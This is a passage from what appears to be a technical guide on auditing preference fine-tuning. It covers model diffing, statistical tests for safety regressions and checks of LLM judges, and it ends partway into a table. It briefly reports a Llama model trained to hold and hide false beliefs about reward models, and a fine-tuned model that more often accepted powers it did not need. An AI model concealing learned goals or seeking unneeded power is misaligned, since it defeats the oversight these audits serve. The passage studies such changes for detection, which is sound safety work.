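Loss of variety isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the target data contains, and that SFT can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

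Whether fine-tuning appears to increase or reduce variety can depend on the measure. On PRISM, a score for variety in wording rose from 0.24 in the pretrained model to 0.70 in the final Instruct version, even as the answers became more similar in meaning. Variation in meaning among answers was almost the same for the final Think and Instruct versions, but the Think version's answers contradicted one another more often. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those contradictions reflect a range of opinions or inconsistency. Their measures also don't show which views disappeared, so developers also need stance labels.

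### Is a narrower range a fault?

Post-training is supposed to make good answers common and bad ones rare, so one can argue that narrowing is its purpose. Some of the lost variety is certainly no loss. Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers to see how much of the reduction in variety came from removing wrong ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the reduction remained. On math problems, 57–64% remained, and on a test of following instructions, 83% did.

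Models that keep more variety can also perform worse. Versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept about 93% of the pretrained model's variety on average, but they solved only 50–61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 80% for the Instruct version and 93% for the Think version. An LLM judge also preferred the Instruct and Think versions' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, although their stories were much more alike.

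The argument is weaker for contested questions, where there are no agreed answers to show which opinions are mistaken. A developer may have good reasons to want a consistent default, but a 60% majority among labellers doesn't justify giving nearly every user the majority's view. Low variety can also occur without bias. If a model explained the main positions every time, its answers would barely vary between samples, but each user would still see the range of opinion.

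Dierking and colleagues distinguish acceptable narrowing from damage. They argue that an assistant may suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it switches when it learns that the user is vegan. They therefore measure a model's default answers separately from its steerability, meaning its ability to adopt another perspective on request.

They trained models towards one side of each of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, using SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. The favoured side came to dominate the default answers, even on topics that training hadn't covered. The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to. Weaker regularisation towards the starting model made this problem worse in both DPO and RLHF.

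The researchers then asked the models which of two answers matched a given perspective. When steering failed, the models usually failed this test too, so refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small share of the failures. A short round of SFT on recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability in Llama 3.1 from near zero to more than 90% and mostly preserved the trained default. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

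Such one-sided training is an extreme case because ordinary preference data mixes many aims. The multiple-choice format may also make the loss look worse than it is. When the models answered in their own words, steerability declined later in training, and some checkpoints could still argue for a position they no longer chose from a list. Developers should ask each opinion question without specifying a perspective and again with a request for each side, in both formats. If the default shifts but the model can still argue both sides, developers can decide whether they want the new default. If the model can no longer argue both sides, users have lost an ability that a different prompt may not restore.

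Developers can also set the range of opinions directly. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the RLHF objective, for moving away from a chosen mix of perspectives. In the notation of section 1, with λ as the weight of this penalty, the best solution is

share of a perspective ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, where α = λ / (β + λ)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce a 95–5 split between two perspectives and the target is 50–50. With λ equal to β, α is 0.5 and the split becomes about 81–19. A larger λ brings the split closer to the target. The relative probabilities of answers within each perspective stay the same, so the better-scoring arguments for each side remain more likely than the weaker ones. A practical version that uses LLM judges to label stances moved the mix of opinions closer to the target in two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter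 Llama model.

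## Finding changes nobody thought to test

The tests in the last five sections check for changes that somebody had already thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no reason to write a test for goblins. A fixed list of tests can also miss a familiar problem if it appears only on a narrow subject. Suppose a training run changes a model's answers to one prompt in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the affected prompts, and if it includes one or two, they will barely change the average.

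Model diffing means searching for differences between two models without choosing a behaviour to test first. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to version control, which lets programmers review what changed in a program instead of rereading all of it. Developers can compare what the two models write or how they process text. They can also search the preference data before training to predict what training on it will change.

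### Comparing answers

The simplest approach only requires sending prompts to both models. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model B uses more tables".

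A language model that is asked for differences will usually find some, so Kempf and colleagues checked each hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts. For each prompt, a judge decided whether the behaviour was stronger in one model's answer, and if so, which. Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

frequency = share of prompts on which the judge sees a difference in the behaviour

accuracy = share of those prompts on which the hypothesis names the right model

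A single score would mix up rare, reliable differences with common, weak ones. If the judge sees a difference on 10% of prompts and always picks model B, model B leads by 10 percentage points. The lead is also 10 points if the judge sees a difference on every prompt but picks model B only 55% of the time.

Kempf and colleagues compared this approach with one that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler signals called features. Some features respond to something recognisable, such as the vertical bars in a table. The SAE method runs both sets of answers through a third model with an SAE attached and picks out features that are active much more often on one set.

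The language model and the SAE method were about equally accurate. Both found an undocumented shift towards structured formatting between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a direct count confirmed it. Markdown tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the newer preview's, while the share of answers with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language model described the increase in tables as using tables to organise information, whereas the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that answers had become shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

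Both methods missed the change when researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. The methods instead picked up shorter and less detailed answers, a real side effect of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that none of the answers expressed the assumption, and that few of the WildChat prompts gave it a chance to appear. The choice of prompts therefore matters as much as the method. Developers should add prompts from their product's main uses and from the preference data itself, where narrow changes are most likely to show.

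*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with stricter safeguards against false leads. The method groups prompts by topic and proposes one hypothesis per group about how the two models' answers differ, typically from 20 pairs of answers. A language model then scores fresh answers by how well they fit the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote each one. The method keeps a hypothesis only if the two models' scores differ by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The correction is meant to limit false leads to at most 5% of the hypotheses kept, on average.

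To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn. In every run, at least one surviving hypothesis matched the persona, even though the prompts were about other traits. The signals were weaker for a model changed by training. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 hypotheses survived on one set of prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.74. This means that, given one answer from each model, someone using the scores could tell which model wrote which answer about three times in four. A difference that survives the test is probably real, but somebody still has to read the list and decide which differences matter.

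### Comparing the models' internals

A developer who has both models' weights can also look for changes that don't show up in sampled answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds a model's activations from only a few features at a time. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models and gives each feature a separate strength in each model. A feature that is strong in one model and nearly absent in the other is a possible difference between them.

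Ordinary crosscoder training favours features that both models share, because a shared feature helps rebuild both sets of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation where they knew the right answers, this recovered more of the concepts unique to one model but usually produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false lead. Comparing Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature changed the model's answers accordingly. Training the crosscoder took 100 million pairs of activations.

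Those models came from different developers. Two checkpoints from the same run are much more alike, and a feature that differs between them may reflect the text used to train the SAE rather than the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to train an SAE on the starting model, then continue its training in stages that change the text and the model separately. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) instead changes crosscoder training to prioritise differences between the models. This method found the features responsible for planted behaviours in ten test models. It outperformed SAE-based methods but only matched methods that don't use an SAE.

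Without using an SAE, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token. They run both models on ordinary web text, note the 100 tokens at each position whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, and count how often each token appears among them. They recommend using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages. Fine-tuning on documents about baking, for example, may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else. The count can reveal this rise even when it is too small to affect what the model writes.

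Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Two of the beliefs were that reward models favour recipes with chocolate and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" were both among the top tokens, and at least a third of the beliefs had a related token. Running the models on Spanish or multilingual text also brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. An auditor without the list of beliefs would learn less. "Chocolate" is a useful clue, but Kocher and colleagues also matched "math" and "JavaScript" to beliefs, and those tokens are too general to suggest a particular belief on their own.

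Diff Mining needs the next-token scores from both models, and the models must divide text into the same tokens. Outsiders usually can't get those scores from a commercial model, but a developer comparing its own checkpoints can.

Results on planted behaviours probably overstate how well these methods would work after ordinary preference fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The change in activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text was often enough to identify that purpose. An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Diff Mining outperformed this activation method even when the mixture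 had twice as much pretraining text as fine-tuning text, but preference data covers far more topics than that fine-tuning text.

### Predicting changes from the preference data

In June 2026, Goodfire announced a way to predict what a preference dataset will teach a model before training on it. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method and apply it to Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, OLMo 3's preference data:

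1. They train an SAE on the SFT checkpoint and run it over both answers in each of about 260,000 preference pairs, recording which features are active in each answer.
2. They group features that tend to be active together. Each of the 814 groups represents a broader concept, such as Jewish and Christian religious practice.
3. They sort the pairs into 512 clusters by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. If they sorted by the difference between chosen and rejected answers, the clusters would show such differences by construction.
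4. In each cluster, they measure how much more common each concept is in chosen answers than in rejected ones, then subtract the same figure for the rest of the data. Without the subtraction, longer chosen answers could make every concept look preferred. They keep only differences that have the same direction in both halves of the data.
5. A language model describes the clusters, and a person reads examples from those with the largest differences.
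6. After DPO, they sample answers from the checkpoints before and after training and check whether the concepts shifted as predicted.

A second version of the method first groups prompts that share a concept, then measures how the chosen answers to those prompts differ from the rejected ones. This makes it better suited to finding behaviour that appears only on narrow subjects.

The reported R² of 0.9 compares two numbers for each group of features: how much more active the group is in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and how much more active it is in the DPO model's answers than in the SFT checkpoint's. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, so concepts that are more common in chosen answers tend to become more common after training. The R² doesn't mean that the method finds 90% of the changes in behaviour. The models also answered prompts from Dolci, so the figure doesn't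 show how well the predictions would hold on others.

The R² of 0.9 also applies only to the version that starts from the answers. The version that starts from the prompts, which found the strangest behaviours described below, reached 0.58. Goodfire's announcement gives only the higher figure. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers.

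Dolci is public, so other researchers can check the predictions. It would be useful to know whether a language model that only reads the preference pairs would do as well as Goodfire's method. Goodfire argues that such a model would have to guess what training will teach, but its announcement has no figures comparing the two. When Kempf and colleagues compared answers, the language model did about as well as the SAE. The language model is also easier to set up, since Goodfire's method needs the weights of the model being fine-tuned and an SAE, which took 750 million tokens of text to train.

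### Goblins, invented links and dead fish

Bhalla and colleagues planted a problem in the training data so they could test their repairs on a known case. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to mention goblins, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen answer mentioned them. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions.

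Four repairs made mentions of goblins much less common. One left the goblin words out of training, and another subtracted a goblin score from the training reward. A third added an instruction to mention goblins during training and removed it afterwards. Because the instruction already made goblins likely, training put less pressure on the model to mention them more in general. The fourth adjusted the model's activations during training, which had a similar effect. Goodfire reports that its method identified and removed the habit, but the researchers built their goblin detector from examples written to contain goblins. The experiment is therefore better evidence that they can remove a known habit than that they can discover an unknown one.

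The search of the original Dolci data is better evidence that this kind of search can find unexpected changes. It found the harmful requests framed as fiction (section 6), the flattery about physics (section 4) and several behaviours that few people would have thought to test.

One change nobody had thought to test for was an increase in invented links. Across 100 prompts asking for information on sensitive topics, the SFT checkpoint gave 37 web addresses that didn't work, and the DPO model gave 412. The DPO model gave many more links overall, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in helpfulness.

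Another cluster contained requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen answers described the scene in detail, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories. The data also taught the model about benchmarks. When given a description of a benchmark with the name removed, the SFT checkpoint named it correctly 8% of the time and the DPO model 25%.

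The table shows how well the repairs worked on Llama 3.1 8B. The fan-fiction score runs from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more of the unwanted content.

| Behaviour | SFT | DPO | DPO, best data filter | DPO, best reward adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Benchmark named correctly | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
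| Fish fan fiction | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | not reported |

Only the increase in harmful answers disappeared completely. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer undid only about 15% of the rise in invented links. Filtering barely changed the fan-fiction score, and removing the whole cluster of fish stories left it at 3.91, slightly higher than with ordinary DPO. Every behaviour except harmful answers had only 100 test prompts, so the small differences between repairs mean little.

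Excess formatting was easier to reduce, but when Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold type, the model often used fewer tables and emoji too.

### Why filtering the data often fails

The fish stories may have persisted after filtering because the preference data was not their only source. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar stories in OLMo 3's SFT data. The SFT checkpoint had probably already learned to write such stories, and other preference pairs about fan fiction could then have strengthened the tendency.

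Rosser and Lee tested filtering more broadly, on SFT data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, training a small add-on instead of the whole model to save compute. They picked seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random, since losing any training data can weaken a behaviour.

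Removing the training examples ranked highest for a behaviour generally reduced it no more than removing examples at random, except for refusals. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model use such phrases less often. Deleting all bold formatting from the examples didn't reduce the model's use of bold type either. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the seven behaviours.

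The ranking methods do work when a behaviour has a single, distinct source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones, which made the model give misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. An LLM judge found 97% of the risky examples, and removing the 6,000 examples it ranked highest cut the rate to zero. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours were already part of an assistant-like character the model had learned before SFT, and that almost any chat data can bring out this character.

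Their main experiments used 1% of the SFT data and no preference pairs, so filtering might work differently in a full DPO run. Results from preference data are also mixed, though. Filtering restored many refusals in OLMo models (section 6) but didn't reduce OLMo 3's sycophancy (section 4).

A developer who finds examples that look responsible for a behaviour still has to test whether removing them fixes it. This means retraining without them and comparing the result with a model trained without the same number of randomly chosen examples. Retraining was the largest cost in Rosser and Lee's project, so it makes sense to check first, on new prompts, that the behaviour is common or harmful enough to be worth removing.

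## Telling a real regression from noise

Test results can change even when the model hasn't. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the scores changed. With different hardware or serving software, up to 2.8% of them changed. Rounding errors depend on details such as how the server groups requests, and they can alter a word and then everything after it. The score changes mostly cancelled out, and overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points. On a test with a few hundred prompts, though, chance alone can produce a difference that looks like the effect of training.

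### Keeping the conditions the same

Both checkpoints need the same prompts, chat template, system prompt, sampling settings, length limit and judge, including the judge's version and instructions. The *Best Practice* document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) recommends keeping graders and rubrics the same and recording the other settings. The document covers capability tests and excludes refusal tests, but this advice suits both.

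The chat template marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and the wrong one can make a working model look broken. When Menezes and colleagues gave a Manacá checkpoint three chat formats it had not been trained on, the average probability of its tokens fell from 0.66 to 0.35. In one format, it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo. They also found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of a model's answers, so they regenerated every model's answers with a limit of 1,024. Preference fine-tuning often makes answers longer, so a limit that suits the SFT checkpoint may be too short afterward.

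Developers should also keep the reasoning setting the same when comparing models, and test both modes if users can switch reasoning off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and asked whether it would accept resources or powers it didn't need. With reasoning off, it declined them 30.4 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the gap was 1.2 points, which was within the noise. Kaplan used SFT on deliberately harmful data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to preference fine-tuning.

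### Comparing the checkpoints prompt by prompt

Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints on the same 500 harmful requests, and the harmful compliance rate rises from 4% to 6%:

| | New checkpoint complies | New checkpoint refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint complies | 12 | 8 |
| Old checkpoint refuses | 18 | 462 |

Only the 26 requests with different outcomes show whether compliance went up or down. If training had no effect on compliance, each of them would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish model with Llama, calculates how often chance would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8:

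p = 2 × probability of 18 or more heads in 26 tosses ≈ 0.08

That p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With the same proportions on 2,000 requests, the split would be 72 to 32 and p would be about 0.0001.

The factor of two allows for a change in either direction. Kübler and colleagues leave it out because they only look for models that got worse, and their version gives p ≈ 0.04 for the same 500 requests. Developers should therefore choose between the two versions before they see the results.

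A test that treated the two sets of answers as independent would give p ≈ 0.15, because it would not account for both checkpoints answering the same requests. Kübler and colleagues estimate that this mistake overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison between a model and a compressed version of it.

Comparing prompt by prompt can also reveal differences between models with the same overall rate. The final Manacá model and one of its competitors each refused 17 of 184 harmless requests, but they did not refuse any of the same requests.

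A p-value doesn't show how large the change is, so developers should also report a confidence interval. With b requests newly fulfilled, c newly refused and N in total,

standard error of the change = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

For the 500 requests, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 4 points. For the 2,000, the interval narrows to 1 to 3 points.

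These calculations assume that the requests are independent. Counting six rewordings of one question as six independent questions makes the interval too narrow. Kaplan handles this by resampling whole questions with all their rewordings. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, notes that allowing for repeated samples of the same item can more than triple the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparisons that are both paired and grouped in this way.

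### Prompts, answers and training seeds

The measured change would have been different with another set of prompts or another sample of answers. It would also have been different after a second training run with another random seed, which controls choices such as the order of the training data. Roughly,

variance of the measured change = P / N + A / (N × K) + S / R

where N is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers sampled per prompt and R is the number of training runs. P, A and S measure how much the change varies between prompts, between answers to the same prompt and between training runs.

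With one answer per prompt, a developer can estimate the combined effect of P and A, which the confidence interval above already includes, but can't separate them. Sampling more answers to the same prompts lets the developer do so. Rerunning the test on fixed prompts shows only the variation between answers, and Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that some published error bars cover only this variation. A developer can't estimate S from a single training run, no matter how many prompts the test includes.

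Sampling several answers per prompt helps most when A is large. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Which sources of variation matter depends on the decision. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer checking a list of known jailbreaks may care only about that list, and can then ignore variation between prompts. In most safety tests, though, the prompts stand in for requests users haven't made yet, so variation between prompts matters. Seed variation matters when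 deciding whether a dataset or method is harmful, but not when deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint.

Seed variation differs between projects, so developers can't assume that another project's figure applies to their own. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the drop in the web version's refusal rate had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.5 points across three DPO runs on UltraFeedback, depending on the benchmark. But two Llama runs in section 5's Arabic study ended with over-refusal rates 45 points apart. Even three runs give only a rough estimate of seed variation. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one measured.

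### Running many tests

If training changed nothing, a developer who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test would need p < 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms but can find more real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods also work when the tests are correlated.

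Correction makes real harm harder to detect, which is a serious drawback in a safety test. Developers can reduce this problem by naming a few main tests in advance and treating other results as leads to check on new prompts. The largest observed changes also tend to be exaggerated, and retesting corrects for this. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour and chose the two with the clearest shifts. One of them dropped 12 points on newly written questions, compared with about 18 in the preliminary run.

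Kaplan's overall score across the seven behaviours didn't move in that preliminary run, which shows how an average can hide a change. Suppose a test has 50 harmful requests in each of ten categories. In nine categories, the fine-tuned model fulfils four requests it used to refuse and refuses four it used to fulfil. In the tenth, it newly fulfils 14 and newly refuses one, so compliance there rises by 26 percentage points. Overall compliance rises by only 2.6 points, and a McNemar test on all 500 requests gives p ≈ 0.20. For the tenth category alone, p is about 0.001, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests.

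Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test, which finds the task with the strongest evidence of a decline, then simulates how strong the strongest evidence would be if every change were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, pooling all the tasks gave p = 0.21, while the max drop test gave p = 0.014. Pooling works better when the decline is spread across many tasks, so it makes sense to decide in advance to use both and correct for running two tests.

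### Showing that harm stayed within a limit

"No significant change" may only mean that the test was too small. Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, this was between 11 and 23 points. Refusals fell from 87% to 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, an 8-point drop that the test couldn't distinguish from noise. The Qwen3-8B result in section 3 was inconclusive for the same reason.

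A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any harm is small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that the developer sets a margin before the run, then checks whether the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of it. If harmful compliance may rise by at most two points, the upper end of the interval for the increase must be below two points. The table applies this limit to four possible results, with approximate intervals.

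| Requests | Newly fulfilled / newly refused | Change, with 95% interval (points) | McNemar p | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 / 2 | +1.0 (−3.4 to 5.4) | 1.00 | Not shown |
| 500 | 6 / 4 | +0.4 (−0.8 to 1.6) | 0.75 | Yes |
| 500 | 18 / 8 | +2.0 (0.0 to 4.0) | 0.08 | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 60 / 30 | +0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) | 0.002 | Yes |

The first three results all show "no significant change", but only the second is reassuring. In the fourth, compliance almost certainly rose, but by less than the developer had decided to tolerate.

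Stricter limits need larger tests. If 5.2% of requests change outcome, as in the first example, and training has no real effect, a test of about 1,000 requests has an 80% chance of meeting a two-point limit. For the same chance of meeting a one-point limit, the test needs about 4,100.

Developers have to choose the margin before they see the interval, because otherwise they can pick one just wide enough to contain it. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) fixed a margin of two points before any training, because that was about two standard errors for its test. This is a sensible way to decide what a test can measure, but a safety margin should also depend on how much harm the extra answers could do. A developer might accept a two-point rise for mild insults but not for weapons instructions.

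A developer who requires a model to pass every non-inferiority test doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. If the model has regressed beyond the limit on one test, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, and adding more tests can't raise its chance of passing them all. But requiring every pass also makes harmless runs more likely to fail. A harmless run with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only about a 1% chance of passing them all, so each test needs enough examples to make such failures rare.

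### Checking the judge

Everything so far assumes that the judge labels answers correctly. If h is the true share of harmful answers, s is the share of those that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A true rise in harmful answers from 4% to 6% would appear as a rise from 5.1% to 6.7%, slightly too small but in the right direction. Now suppose the true rate stays at 4%, but training changes the model's style and the judge wrongly flags 4% of the new checkpoint's harmless answers. The measured rate would still rise from 5.1% to 7.0%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both of the judge's error rates into its estimates, but developers still have to measure those rates separately for each checkpoint.

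People should therefore label answers from both checkpoints without knowing which model wrote them. They should start with the prompts whose verdict changed, because these determine the result of the paired test. In the first example, this means reading 52 answers. They should also label answers to a random sample of the other prompts, where the judge may have missed a change. Small samples can't measure rare errors. Among 60 harmless answers, a judge that wrongly flags 2% would make about one mistake on average, and a judge that flags 4% would make about two. Kaplan's check of the judge was fairly weak, because it used 60 answers and a person labelled only 20 of them, while an AI assistant labelled all 60.

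Reading the flagged answers can also change the result. An automatic search for refusals suggested that the final Manacá model had complied with six of 218 harmful requests. When Menezes and colleagues read those six answers, they found only one real safety failure.

Studies disagree about how much noise the judge adds because they measure different things. Kaplan attributes only 2–16% of the variability in a comparison to the judge, because scoring the same answers again with the same judge gave nearly the same labels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared three judges on a safety benchmark and found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Adding more prompts would not reduce the variance from this source. Standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% too small across Messing's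 safety and ideology tests. Using the same judge for both checkpoints cancels any general strictness or leniency, but not a bias towards one checkpoint's style, such as a preference for longer answers (section 2), so it is worth repeating the comparison with a second judge.

A judge can also fail without producing an error message. When Claude refused to score two of the six safety items in the Manacá evaluation (section 5), the API returned a successful response and recorded the refusal only in the stop-reason field. Menezes and colleagues then checked all eight earlier reports that used the test and found the same two scores missing from each. They changed the software to show how many items each average covers and how often the judge refused.

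In that case, every model lost the same two items, so the comparison was still fair, though it covered less. The failure would be worse if the judge refused mainly when an answer was harmful. Suppose the new checkpoint gives 30 harmful answers to 500 requests, up from 20, and the judge refuses to score 12 of the 30. If the software drops those 12, the measured rate will be 18 out of 488, or 3.7%, and the new checkpoint will look slightly safer than the old one, whose rate was 4%. Developers should count the judge's refusals separately for each checkpoint and have a person score the answers the judge refused to score.

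## Which checks open training tools run

Open training libraries automatically record the numbers described in section 2, which cover only the preference pairs. Other checks require changing a setting, writing a few lines of code or running a separate evaluation tool.

### What the trainers record

TRL is Hugging Face's library for post-training. The company's *TRL v1.0* lists the trainers for DPO, reward models and GRPO among the stable parts of version 1.0, which was released in March 2026. During a DPO run, TRL logs the numbers from section 2 and two others that are easy to misread. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and token accuracy is the share of tokens in the chosen answers that the model ranks first. TRL computes both on the text of the preference pairs, so neither measures how varied or correct the model's own answers are.

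If a developer supplies held-out preference pairs, TRL computes the same metrics on them. Developers can also add their own metric function, but Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows that it receives the model's predictions for existing text, not newly written answers. Hugging Face warns that custom metrics don't work with the Liger kernel, an option that cuts memory use by 60%. Developers short of memory may therefore have to do without custom metrics.

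Checks on new answers require a callback, which is code that the trainer runs at set points during training. Hugging Face's *Callbacks*, for version 1.12, describes two useful ones:

- `LogCompletionsCallback` has the model answer prompts from the evaluation data and saves the answers for someone to read.
- `WeaveCallback` can also score each answer with functions that the developer writes.

A scoring function receives one prompt and one answer, so to run the two-turn sycophancy test from section 4, the developer can put the question, the correct answer and the user's objection into the prompt and score only the model's reply. This is a fair substitute if the test uses questions that the model already answers correctly.

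Another callback, Hugging Face's experimental *WinRateCallback*, compares the trained model with the reference model it started from. It generates answers from both, shuffles their order and asks a judge which is better. It measures only win rate. The callback was available in version 0.26, but the main callbacks page for version 1.12 doesn't list it.

Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, logs much the same numbers. Its guide, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, lists the loss, accuracy, margin and two rewards, and doesn't discuss evaluation. An older version of the guide ended by referring users to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. That version's example command ran only IFEval, the instruction-following test from section 6. A separate tutorial, *DPO and Preference Learning*, ends by recommending a win rate against a baseline.

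The older guide also shows why developers shouldn't compare margins across tools or versions. Its sample log has a chosen reward of 0.0536 and a rejected reward of 0.0322. The difference is 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, a tenth of that. β was 0.1, so the software probably multiplied the margin by β twice. The logged loss of 0.684 supports this, because an average margin of 0.0021 can't produce a loss below 0.692. The margins in the newer tutorial are correct.

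Tinker offers more during SFT and reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *Evaluations* tutorial explains how to attach tests that run every few steps, including any Inspect test, so a developer doing RLHF could track over-refusal or sycophancy throughout the run. The tutorial doesn't mention DPO. Tinker's own ready-made tests wouldn't cover over-refusal or sycophancy, though. Version 0.4.0 of Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook*, the library of training recipes, lists 12 benchmarks with verified scores, all testing knowledge, math, coding or instruction-following. The benchmarks that NVIDIA lists for its NeMo RL trainer are similar, with competition math, science questions and MMLU.

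Ai2 used its Open Instruct library to train Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes the usual metrics, but Open Instruct's default loss adjusts for answer length, which is another reason not to compare its margins with TRL's. Evaluation runs as a separate job on Ai2's own cluster. One of Ai2's example commands loops over the SFT, DPO and final versions of a model and submits each to the same tests, which is the stage-by-stage comparison that section 1 recommends. Another runs a set of safety tests on a DPO model. Outsiders can read these commands but can't use the cluster, and according to the DPO guide, Ai2 hasn't worked out how to make its internal evaluation tools available to others.

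The table summarises what each library offers for a DPO run. "Not found" means the documentation doesn't mention the feature, but it may still exist in the code.

| Library | Runs by default | Available with a setting or short code | Needs another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
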